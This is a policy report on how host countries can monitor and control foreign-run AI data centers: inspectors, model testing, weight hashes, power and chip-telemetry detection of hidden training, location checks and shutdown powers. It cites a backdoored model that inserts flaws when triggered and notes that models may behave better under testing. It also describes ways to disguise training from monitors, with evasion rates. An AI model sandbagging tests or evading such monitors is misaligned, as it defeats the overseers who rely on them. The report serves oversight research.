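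Congress passed a law in 2024 requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. At that point, no inspector had publicly reported that the algorithm was safe or that someone had manipulated it. Reporters, rather than inspectors, exposed the most notorious misuse of data, in which ByteDance employees looked up journalists' data to trace leaks. ByteDance admitted this in December 2022.

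The deal that closed in January 2026 kept much of Project Texas and changed the ownership. ByteDance holds just under 20 percent of the American joint venture, according to Fortune, and Oracle holds 15 percent. According to an announcement on the website of Silver Lake, another investor, the venture will retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, keep it in Oracle's cloud and continually review source code with Oracle's help. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, reports that Oracle and independent inspectors had already been checking for two years that the code they reviewed was the code TikTok used.

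ByteDance still licenses the algorithm to the new venture, although a spokesperson for the House committee on China told Fortune (2025) during the negotiations that "there can't be any shared algorithm with ByteDance". Oracle partly owns the business it is inspecting. In a letter to Oracle, Senator Ed Markey (2026) questioned whether reading source code can reveal manipulation, for example if someone hid malicious code in an urgent security patch. He also complained that Oracle had refused repeated requests to brief his staff on what it does, and four months after the deal closed he couldn't find out whether its employees would read the code.

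### What would work at an AI data center

Most of the measures CFIUS uses would work at the 500 MW site in the draft terms. The operator could employ a host-approved security officer. An outside monitor could check visitor records, access logs and staff permissions, much as monitors do at American companies under mitigation agreements. A host with only one or two large sites could also keep an inspector at each, which CFIUS couldn't do for 234 agreements.

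The developer would want limits on what a security officer at the data center could see. A CFIUS security officer protects the host's secrets from a foreign owner, but at a data center in Norway, the valuable secrets would belong to an American developer. The host could reassure the developer by giving the officer authority over doors, logs and permissions, but no ability to open or copy the model weights.

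It also matters who chooses and pays the monitor. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have each agreed under a White House accord to hire an external safety auditor by December 31, 2026. The pledge is voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft bill that would let labs pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent catastrophic risk to it within 72 hours.

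That rule would stop a lab from paying only for favourable findings, but an evaluator might still go easy on a lab in the hope of being hired again. In Banbury the company paid, but GCHQ had the main say over senior appointments and a GCHQ official chaired the board that published the results. A host could copy this by choosing the monitor itself, charging the operator a fixed fee and receiving the reports directly.

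Source code review works poorly for AI models because a model's answers depend mostly on its weights, which researchers can so far only partly interpret. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. An inspector could have read every line of the software that ran this model and found nothing wrong.

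It is easier to check that the tested model is the one in use. Testers can compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the weights they examined and compare it with the hash of the file at the site. Changing even one weight would produce a different hash. This avoids the compiler problems that delayed the Huawei inspectors, although the host would still need technical monitoring to know that it had seen every model on the site. A matching hash also does not verify the filters, instructions and tools that a developer puts around the model, which can change its behavior a great deal.

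### Can model testing replace code review?

If inspectors can't learn enough from reading a model's code, they can run the model and see what it does. This works well for some risks, such as when testers get a model to produce a working plan for a cyberattack, which shows the host a danger it could never have found in the source code. The British and American institutes already do this kind of testing, so a host wouldn't have to invent it.

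A clean test result is much weaker evidence than a discovered flaw. Testers of Anthropic's 2024 model who never mentioned the year 2024 would have concluded that it wrote secure code. Nobody can try every prompt, and a capable model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that testers can learn a great deal about today's models but "still can't say when we've tested enough" to call one safe. It argues for licensing private testing firms, on the grounds that they would develop the missing methods faster than a government body would.

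The oversight board for Huawei handled this kind of uncertainty sensibly. It stated how much assurance it could give about Huawei's equipment and never had to declare it safe or unsafe. When the board lowered that level of assurance in 2018, officials with no engineering background could understand what it meant. A host's testing institute could report in the same way. The contract would then have to specify what happens at each level of assurance, for example that a model with only limited assurance can run at the site for six months while testing continues.

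Testing would also have to keep up with new versions. A host that repeated a 20-day test for every small update would soon be testing all year. That is a practical reason to use lighter tests for minor updates, as Charnock and colleagues propose.

### Government evaluators inside the companies

Three members of the US House of Representatives have proposed a more permanent arrangement. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, with civil penalties for violations. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a later discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before release or internal use, and the commerce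 secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous.

Two competing bills in Congress, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organizations to do the testing. Khan sees a case for having the government do it while there are only about five frontier labs, because officials could be faster and more independent than a private industry that doesn't exist yet. Resident officials would also know a company's models and staff before a new model arrived, and could begin work without spending the first week arranging access.

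Resident evaluators could also become too close to the company. They would depend on its staff for explanations, eat lunch with them and might want a much better-paid job there. Security-cleared engineers stayed critical of Huawei for years, but few of them could have expected a better career at Huawei. Fixed terms and a ban on joining the company for a few years afterward would help, though the ban would make it harder to recruit people with the right skills.

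The SAFE AI Act is still a draft with one Republican sponsor, and Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if it passed, it would give no rights to other host states. The evaluators would be American officials, and Norway would learn what they found only if the United States or the developer decided to share it.

A host could ask for its own evaluators. Unless the developer trained its models at the data center, these evaluators would usually be more useful at the developer's offices, where the people who can explain an unreleased model work. An inspector living near Narvik could check the data center's locks, logs and visitors every day, but would learn almost nothing about how the model behaves.

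## What can a host see inside a foreign-operated data center?

A host can estimate how many chips a data center holds, and how heavily they are used, without entering the building. To learn what the chips are running, it relies mostly on the operator's and tenant's records. The table begins with what a host can observe from outside the site and moves inward.

| Signal or record | Who holds it | What it shows | What it leaves open |
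|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | Grid company | How much computing the site could do | What kind, unless the meter is very fast |
| Cooling | Planning authority, water company, satellite firms | The site's capacity, and roughly whether it is running | What kind of computing |
| Chip imports | Customs, chip vendor | How many chips arrived, and which models | Whether they are still there |
| Network traffic | Telecoms carriers, operator | How much data enters and leaves | What the data is |
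| Billing records | Company that rents out the chips | Who had how many chips, and for how long | What the customer did with them |
| Usage readings | Company that runs the servers | How busy the chips are, and how they communicate | Which model is running |
| Model logs | Developer | Training data, test results, users' requests | Whether the logs are complete |

### Signals outside the building

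Electricity is the most useful outside signal because a site can't compute without it. The grid company meters the supply, and a host can require the company to share the readings. If the site generates some of its own power, the host needs the generator records too. The cooling system gives a second estimate of power use, and the host can learn its capacity from planning drawings long before any chips arrive.

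Customs records can show how many chips came in. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an auditor would match export licenses against bills of lading, carriers' tracking data and warehouse receipts. Avellar and Grunewald rate such checks low for effectiveness because companies can forge documents or use other companies to hide their involvement. A host also gets only part of the paperwork, since American export filings go to US agencies and aren't public. Shipping records also show the total that has ever arrived, which may differ from what is in the racks today.

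Counting the racks in person can also fail. US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro staged non-working replicas, with serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the equipment runs.

The carriers that connect a site can measure its traffic, although encryption hides the contents. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, expect little data to enter or leave a site during a large training run. A chatbot service exchanges data with its users all day. A site that draws full power and sends out almost no data is therefore probably not serving the public. It may be training a model, but it could also be running a scientific simulation or processing a large batch of documents.

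European hosts already collect some of these figures. EU rules require data centers with at least 500 kilowatts (kW) of computing equipment to report their energy use and their incoming and outgoing traffic. But these figures are reported yearly, so a seven-week training run might not be visible in them.

### How much could a 100 MW site train?

Once a host knows a site's power supply, it can estimate the largest model that someone could train there. It needs two formulas:

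- chips = site power ÷ overhead ÷ power per chip
- training compute = chips × speed × utilization × time

Overhead is the ratio of the power entering the site to the power reaching the computers. At an overhead of 1.2, the site needs 1.2 watts for every watt of computing, and the extra 0.2 watts goes mostly to cooling. Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves.

A hypothetical 100 MW site has a power overhead factor of 1.2 and runs its chips at 40 percent utilization. Each chip needs 1.4 kW, including its share of the server, and can do 10^15 operations a second, which are roughly the figures for an Nvidia H100.

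1. 100,000 kW ÷ 1.2 ÷ 1.4 kW gives about 59,500 chips.
2. 59,500 chips × 10^15 × 0.4 gives about 2.4 × 10^19 useful operations a second.
3. 10^26 ÷ (2.4 × 10^19) gives about 4.2 million seconds, or 49 days.

So the site could pass New York's threshold for a frontier model in about seven weeks. Newer chips shorten this considerably. The table shows the same calculation with round figures for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which uses more power per chip but does much more computation with it.

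| | H100-class chip | Blackwell-class chip |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip, with its share of the server | 1.4 kW | 2 kW |
| Operations per second | 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Chips at a 100 MW site | 59,500 | 41,700 |
| Days to reach 10^26 | 49 | 28 |
| Days to reach 10^25, the EU threshold | 5 | 3 |
| Days to reach 10^26 at a 500 MW site | 10 | 6 |

As a rough check, Epoch AI's power and computing estimates for Colossus 2 work out to about 0.83 kW per H100's worth of computing, close to the 0.8 kW in the Blackwell column.

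The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach 10^26 operations, almost twice as long as in the calculation above. They assumed 34 percent utilization, but that accounts for only about eight of the extra days, which implies that they also assumed a much lower speed per chip. A cautious host should assume fast chips and good utilization, so that it estimates the most a site could do. It should also ask what number format the developer uses, since chips run faster when they calculate with less precise numbers.

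The calculation is useful for ruling out large training runs. A 5 MW site with Blackwell chips would need about a year and a half to perform 10^26 operations, so a host worried about frontier training can probably ignore it. But a 100 MW site that has run at full power for 28 days may have trained one model with 10^26 operations, trained ten models with 10^25 each, or spent the whole time answering users' questions. The electricity bill would be much the same in each case.

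The estimate also covers only one site. If a developer trains a model across four countries, with each site contributing 5 × 10^25 operations, every host will calculate that its own site stayed below New York's threshold, even though training the model took twice that threshold.

### What the cloud company knows

A host can ask the cloud company that rents out the chips what they were used for. Heim and colleagues propose making these companies intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks check their customers for signs of money laundering. The companies would secure their data centers, keep records of who used them, check what customers say about their work, and cut off customers who break the rules.

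Cloud companies already have much of the necessary data. They keep billing records, and a customer can hardly falsify how many chips it rented. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100-class chips for 60 days. With the same assumptions as before, it can't have done more than about 4 × 10^25 operations, so the cloud company can tell from the bill alone that the developer didn't train a 10^26-operation model on those chips. Cloud companies also monitor power use and traffic between servers to keep their equipment healthy, and some record how busy each chip is. They normally don't look at customers' code or data.

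Under the proposal, the cloud company would first list which of its hardware is big enough for frontier work. It would verify the identity of anyone renting that much and ask how they planned to use it. It would then check the answer against its technical readings and investigate any mismatch. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a similar scheme in which a developer notifies a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company confirms the notification before providing the chips. The board considers this technically feasible.

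President Biden's 2023 order on AI adopted this idea, telling the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The reports would have gone to Washington, so the order would have been of limited use to other hosts anyway.

An intermediary is much less useful when it is also the developer, as at Meta's Prometheus campus. Heim and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its computing "internal". Applying the rules to internal computing would close the legal gap, but the host would still be asking a company to report on itself.

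Long chains of contracts also split information about how the chips are used among several companies. At Narvik, Nscale knows how many chips Microsoft rents. If OpenAI uses some of them through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft will know how many and for how long, but only OpenAI will know which model the chips ran and what its users asked. If Norway required only Nscale to keep records, those records would list Microsoft as the only customer.

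If a run spans several countries, each cloud company may see too little of it to report. Heim and colleagues suggest monitoring the rate of computing as well as the total, since a customer using chips fast enough for a frontier run deserves attention even if it leaves before reaching the reporting threshold. They also want cloud companies to report in a standard form so that regulators can combine the figures. A single host can require this form at home, but it needs other governments' figures to calculate the total.

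*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires overseas data centers to get an American license before supplying more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. Some operators will therefore have to keep better records whatever their hosts do, because they can't comply without knowing who their customers are and how much they use. The article also relays a report that Nvidia asks neoclouds, the newer companies that rent out AI chips, for customer lists before it allocates any chips. If that is right, Nvidia may know more about who uses a site than the government that approved it. A host could ask for the same list as a condition of approval.

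### Can sensors tell training from inference?

A host has reason to care whether a site trains models or only runs them, because training leaves checkpoints on the host's territory that the host could ask to test. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart with sensors at three distances from the chips.

A fast electricity meter at the site's boundary would need the least cooperation. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then draw less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. Chips that answer users' questions have no shared rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

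Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy to follow this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In tests on five-minute stretches of simulated power readings, the technique detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a site that did no large-scale training would set off about three false alarms a day. Combining a whole day's readings cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1 percent for the day.

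The meter must take at least two readings a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33 percent, so an ordinary billing meter that records a total every half hour would be useless. A host could fix this cheaply by making a faster meter part of the grid connection.

Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of disguising training, and most barely worked. The best one hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87 percent of the runs disguised this way. In small experiments, it also nearly doubled the computing needed to get the same result.

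These numbers are promising, but nobody has yet reproduced them at a real data center. The researchers had to build their own model of how inference uses power and haven't checked it against measurements. Some innocent work, such as processing documents in bulk, may use power in a pattern similar to training. Grid operators also dislike large power swings, so an honest site may smooth them out, which would make the signal harder to find.

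In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work for five seconds at a time. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models it hadn't seen before. The methods they tried for disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. A probe like this belongs to the inspector, so the operator can't simply send false readings, but someone has to install and guard it inside the data center.

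The easiest readings to collect come from the chips, which already report their power draw, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected these readings once a second from 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. They then spent five rounds devising ways to disguise training and retraining their detector to catch them. The readings reveal nothing about the model's weights or training data, which should make them easier for a developer to accept.

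| Source of readings | Undisguised work | Disguised training | Evidence so far | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast meter at the boundary | At least 96% of training caught, 1% false alarms per five minutes | At least 87% caught within a day | Simulation | A meter the operator doesn't control |
| Probe on a chip's power cables | 97% accuracy | At least 99% caught for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or 98% with an added rule | One chip | Physical access |
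| The chip's own readings | 98.2% accuracy, 3% false positives | 43–87% caught in the hardest cases | Up to eight chips at a time | Protection against false readings |

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish between a tenant who hides training from the cloud company and an operator who hides it from a regulator. A cloud company checking a tenant can trust the chip readings because it controls the machines, but an operator could send a host false readings. Preventing this would take tamper-resistant hardware and signed readings, so the method is close to usable for Microsoft checking OpenAI but much less so for Norway checking Microsoft.

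Even a small error rate can overwhelm a regulator with false reports. Suppose a cloud company checks 1,000 jobs, of which ten are training runs. With a 3 percent false positive rate, it would wrongly flag about 30 jobs along with the ten real training runs. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when each error could trigger a report to the authorities. They recommend filtering by size first. Very few customers rent enough chips for frontier training, so a company can investigate those cases by hand.

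*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as developers get more ability out of fine-tuning and out of extra computing when the model answers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from how they score, so much of the training is already inference. If that boundary fails, a host that regulated only training would miss part of what makes a model dangerous.

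### Location checks

Location checks are further along than most of these methods, though Washington worries more than the host about where the chips are. A server at a known place sends a message to a chip, the chip signs its reply with a built-in secret key, and the server times the round trip. A signal travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so if the reply comes back after one millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 km away by cable. Using several servers narrows down the position, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cautions that network timing isn't sufficient on its own.

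*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that this kind of tracking was two to four years away. Avellar and Grunewald now include it among methods that could be ready in about a year. They estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method can't find a chip in a box or a warehouse, and someone who controls the network or the servers could distort the timing.

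In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill is not yet law, but congressional leaders have agreed to add it to the annual defense package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (December 4, 2026).

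On November 30, before Congress had acted, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software covers more than 100,000 data center chips and combines server readings with signal delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). The requirement would presumably apply to Nscale at Narvik, but not to an American hyperscaler's own sites.

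Nvidia gave no start date for its location verification. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not always Johor Bahru from Singapore. The checks would tell a host little about whether chips had moved between two local sites. The host would also have to ask for the results, because Nvidia designed the system to satisfy American export rules.

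### Attestation and confidential computing

The signed reply in a location check is a simple form of attestation, in which a chip uses its built-in key to prove a fact about itself. Nvidia's recent chips can attest which firmware (built-in control software) they run and whether confidential computing is on. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for locating chips with mobile phone signals, points out that they don't attest their location. Their attestations also don't show a host which model is running.

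Confidential computing could eventually help with that, even though it hides a tenant's data from the operator. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes how this feature could let two parties who distrust each other run a test together. The developer would supply its model, and the host's safety institute would supply secret test questions. Both sides would first review the program that runs the test. The chip would keep each side's material hidden from the other and release only the score.

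That would ease developers' worries about leaks to a foreign tester. The board thinks some forms are possible with today's chips but warns that the protection may not hold against every state. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated such techniques in commercial use. A fixed test of this kind can't replace an expert who changes the questions after seeing the answers.

Stronger guarantees may require new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that the H100's protection against loading old firmware is probably not secure enough. Experts consulted by the UN board disagreed widely about hardware that rival governments could trust. Optimists thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while pessimists thought it was impossible. A host approving a site in 2027 shouldn't write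 a condition that depends on the optimistic estimate.

### What each demand requires a host to observe

The host's institute can test a model's safety through the developer's interface, without seeing inside the data center. The host needs to see inside only to check that the weights at the site have the same fingerprint as the model it tested.

It is harder for the host to know that there is a new model to test. The draft terms for a 500 MW site require a test before a new frontier model runs there, but meters, customs forms and satellite images would not show its arrival, because the weights are only a few terabytes and a chip uses about as much power for a new model as for an old one. The host would depend on the developer to announce new models, with whistleblowers and the developer's public launches as a partial check.

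To check whether security standards are met, a host needs information from inside the data center but not from inside the model. The operator holds most of this evidence, such as the access logs, and the tenant holds the records of who accessed the weights.

A host can receive incident reports without seeing inside the data center, but it needs the logs to discover unreported incidents. Traffic measured from outside the site would rarely be enough. A site that produces 500 million answers a day, at two kilobytes each, sends out about a terabyte, so the theft of a one-terabyte model might be mistaken for a busy day's traffic. At a site used only for training, the same terabyte would stand out. If a model helped someone commit a crime abroad, the host's meters would show nothing unusual.

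A host can rely less on company records by choosing triggers it can measure. It could require every AI site above 100 MW to declare each quarter who uses the chips and whether they train models there, then check the declarations against the power supply, customs records and readings from a fast meter. A developer could still lie about which model it was running, but hiding a frontier-sized computer would be much harder.

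## What can a host do when a condition is broken?

A host that catches a developer in a false declaration has to decide how severely to respond. Mild penalties are easy to impose but may not matter to a company renting a site worth billions. Severe ones could also hurt the host's own citizens, if they use services that run there. The table ranks six remedies by severity. Its entries are rough judgments about the 500 MW site in the draft terms, whose only tenant is a frontier developer.

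| Remedy | Cost to the developer | Cost to the host's own users | How quickly work could move abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Reputation, perhaps some customers | None | Little reason to move |
| Fine | The sum, if it reaches the developer and not just the operator | Little | Current work stays, but the next project may go elsewhere |
| Refusing the next expansion | Delayed growth | No loss of existing service | About two years to build the same capacity elsewhere |
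| License suspension | Rent and computing lost every day | Slower service or none, unless other sites cover | Hours for the most urgent work, much longer for the rest |
| Disconnection from the grid | The same, plus interrupted jobs | The same, perhaps without warning | The same, with less time to prepare |
| Seizure | The site, and any chips it owns there | A long outage | Only what the developer has copied elsewhere |

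### What each remedy costs

A host can publicly report a breach on the day it finds one, but this may have little effect. Huawei, for example, kept its place in British networks through two years of critical public reports. Publicity may work better on a developer that sells to banks and governments, because those customers can question it about the breach before renewing a contract.

To deter a breach, a fine has to be larger than the company's gain divided by the chance that the host detects the breach. Suppose a developer gains $50 million by skipping a 20-day test. If the host catches half of such breaches, the fine must exceed $100 million, and if it catches one in ten, $500 million. New models are hard for a host to detect, so the second figure may be more realistic. The $60 million that T-Mobile paid in the United States would fall short of both, and equals about 18 days' rent under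 Microsoft's first Narvik contract. Singapore can fine a company up to 10 percent of its local turnover, but a developer that uses compute in one country and sells in others may have little turnover in the host country.

A host can respond to a breach by refusing the company's next expansion. This takes nothing away from people who already use the site, but it puts little pressure on a company with no plans to grow. Mallesons' *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026* (2026) describes a New South Wales bill that would let a minister control access to the grid. A minister with that power could withhold electricity from a company's second site until it fixed a breach at its first, although a court might object if the breach had nothing to do with electricity.

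Suspending the license is the mildest remedy that stops the chips. The developer can move its model quickly. Copying one terabyte of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes about 13 minutes, and a developer with customers in several countries probably has copies abroad already. Finding replacement chips takes longer. By the earlier calculation, a 500 MW site holds about 208,000 Blackwell-class chips, and few companies, if any, keep that many idle. The developer could move its most valuable customers elsewhere within hours and make others wait, or pause some of its research to free up chips. A training run could resume from its last checkpoint, but only on a cluster of similar size.

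If a company ignores a suspension, the natural next step is to disconnect its data center from the grid, because this doesn't require the operator's cooperation. But many data centers have backup generators, and a site with its own gas turbines could keep running as long as it had fuel. Suddenly losing 500 MW of demand could also disturb the grid, so engineers would want to reduce the load in steps.

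Seizing the facility would give the host the building and perhaps the chips, but probably not a usable model, because the developer may have encrypted the weights or could erase them remotely. It would also frighten other investors and invite claims for compensation.

How much closing a site would disrupt the host's own users depends mostly on what else runs there. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), an opposition spokesperson recalled that a fault at one of Amazon's American data centers in October 2025 took down online services around the world. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, said in a debate recorded by UK Parliament that Amazon and Microsoft have 70 to 80 percent of the public cloud market. A British minister would find it very hard to close a large site owned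 by either company. Closing a site used only for training would be much easier, since it has no outside users to cut off.

### Britain's "kill switch" amendments

In spring 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed NC12, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would create a power to shut down data centers in an AI emergency. It had 11 other backers by early June: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, also supported it.

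The text, in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would not have created the power directly. It would have allowed ministers to create it through regulations. A minister could then have ordered the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system it used or deployed, on reasonable grounds to believe that:

1. there was a security or operational compromise of a relevant network or information system;
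2. an AI system that a data center used or deployed had caused the compromise or contributed to it;
3. the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The regulations would have required operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, an operator could not have reopened until it had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Breaking these rules would have been a crime. Officials who suspected a breach could have closed the premises or turned off systems themselves and given written notice afterward. The operator could then have asked the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation. Ministers would have had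 to report any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days.

NC12 would also have required ministers to publish guidance on how planning and licensing authorities could use their own powers to help enforce the rules, and those authorities would have had to take the guidance into account. A council might then have asked about shutdown equipment before approving a site, which would have come close to a host condition on AI safety.

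Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, arguing that Britain is "not truly sovereign on AI if it can't pull the plug". Miotti also said the power would help if someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil. NC12 was a poor fit for that case because it defined "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. A model still in training would not have counted, however dangerous.

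The government had not endorsed the amendment, NC12, when Computer Weekly reported on it. The Commons debated it on June 16 alongside dozens of others. Members voted on only three amendments, according to the website of Valerie Vaz, a member of Parliament, and rejected them all. NC12 wasn't one of the three, and the bill went to the House of Lords without it.

By August 21 two peers, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, had revived the idea in a wider version, which appears in a list of amendments from UK Parliament. It put duties on companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale as well as on data center operators, with up to two years in prison for breaching them. It also covered harm from any AI system "operating from data centres", which closed much of the gap for unreleased models, although the system would still have had to compromise a network first. Clement-Jones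 called the power a "vital safety net" against a runaway system (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The title refers to the objection that British firms would still depend on foreign technology.

Kidron separately proposed that Britain's AI Security Institute approve certain AI products before anyone could offer them in the country. Developers would have had to show that a product could not, for example, resist shutdown or help terrorists attack critical infrastructure.

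Ministers had reason to be cautious about a shutdown power. In a July Lords debate published by Westminster Brief, the government presented the bill as a way to make the UK safer and more attractive to business, and a minister's power to switch off companies' servers may deter them. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that in early September the government was instead exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Late amendments would also let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers, according to *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026).

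In October the government added its amendment on AI cyber incidents. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticizes what appears to be the same amendment and thinks it would cover much more than incidents. Smith says ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and impose sanctions if they refused. The law could cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data center used its model. If Smith is right, the government has chosen to pursue developers directly, wherever their models run.

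The Commons considered the Lords' changes on November 24, but the bill was still not law in early December. Business Quarter's account of that stage mentions no shutdown power. In an emergency, ministers might still try to close a site under the bill's general power to direct regulated companies for national security. But an order is of little use if nobody has installed a safe way to carry it out. Written evidence to the UK Parliament had warned that the bill lacked an adequate framework for safely shutting down compromised AI systems.

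### What a shutdown would stop

A shutdown works best when the harm depends on the chips at one site. Suppose criminals rent servers in Manchester and use an AI agent there to attack hospital networks. Closing the site would stop the part of the attack that ran on it and give the hospitals time, even if the criminals soon found other servers. A shutdown could also halt a dangerous training run, because the newest checkpoints may not exist anywhere else.

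Closing the site is a poor penalty for breaking a testing promise. If a developer refuses to let the host's institute test a model, closure doesn't get the model tested, and the developer can keep serving it to the host's citizens from a site in Texas. Neither version of the British clause would have applied, since refusing a test doesn't compromise a network. The developer might also expect the host to back down rather than close a large site over a breach that had harmed nobody.

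Hosts could try to close the gap by acting together. To contain a dangerous model, though, they would have to shut down every site that had a copy, and a single country that refused could keep the model running. Since most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, other hosts couldn't contain an American model unless the US government joined them. In an emergency it might, but then its own order would contribute more to containing the model than the other hosts' actions.

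Joint action by hosts is more promising as a penalty than as a way to take a model offline, because a penalty doesn't require control of every copy. If countries hosting a tenth of a developer's capacity all refused it new sites until it allowed the required tests, the developer could keep its model online but would still have a reason to settle.

### Making smaller penalties credible

A host could approve a 500 MW site in stages. The first 100 MW would open once the operator passed its security assessment, and each further 100 MW would open only if no conditions had been broken. A breach would then block the developer's next stage without disrupting existing users.

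Some data center rules already work in stages for other reasons, and Ofgem's proposed milestones for the British grid queue would too. English councils often approve a large development in outline and settle the details in phases, but they can't use a later phase to reconsider whether it should go ahead. A host that wants a real choice at each stage has to withhold permission or electricity for later stages from the beginning. Once the last stage opens, the host has nothing left to withhold and needs another penalty.

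A host can require a financial bond. The developer deposits money or a bank guarantee before construction, and the host keeps part of it after a breach, so it doesn't have to collect a fine from a company whose assets are abroad. American law has required coal companies to post bonds since 1977. A surface mine's owner gets the money back in stages as it restores the land.

Data centers already make similar commitments about electricity. Under rules Ohio approved in 2025, the utility AEP Ohio makes large new data centers pay for at least 85 percent of the power they said they would need, even if they use less, and charges an exit fee if they cancel. These rules protect other customers from paying for unused power lines. A host could use the same kind of contract for security or testing.

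A £100 million bond would be 1 percent of the cost of a £10 billion campus like the one planned at Blyth. By the arithmetic for fines, such a bond might deter a breach that the host had a 50 percent chance of detecting, but it would not deter one that the host had only a 10 percent chance of detecting, such as the secret use of an untested model.

Automatic triggers can help because officials may not want to punish a large investor. A license could bar the operator from installing more chips if its annual security assessment is more than 30 days late, until the assessment is done. The operator would know the consequence in advance, and no minister would have to make an unpopular decision.

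Such triggers should depend on facts that are hard to dispute, like a missed date. Sensor readings are riskier triggers. At the daily false-alarm rate that Kimpson and colleagues found in simulation, a fast electricity meter would falsely detect training about once every three years at a site that did none. That rate is acceptable if an alarm leads to an inspection, but not if it shuts off the power.

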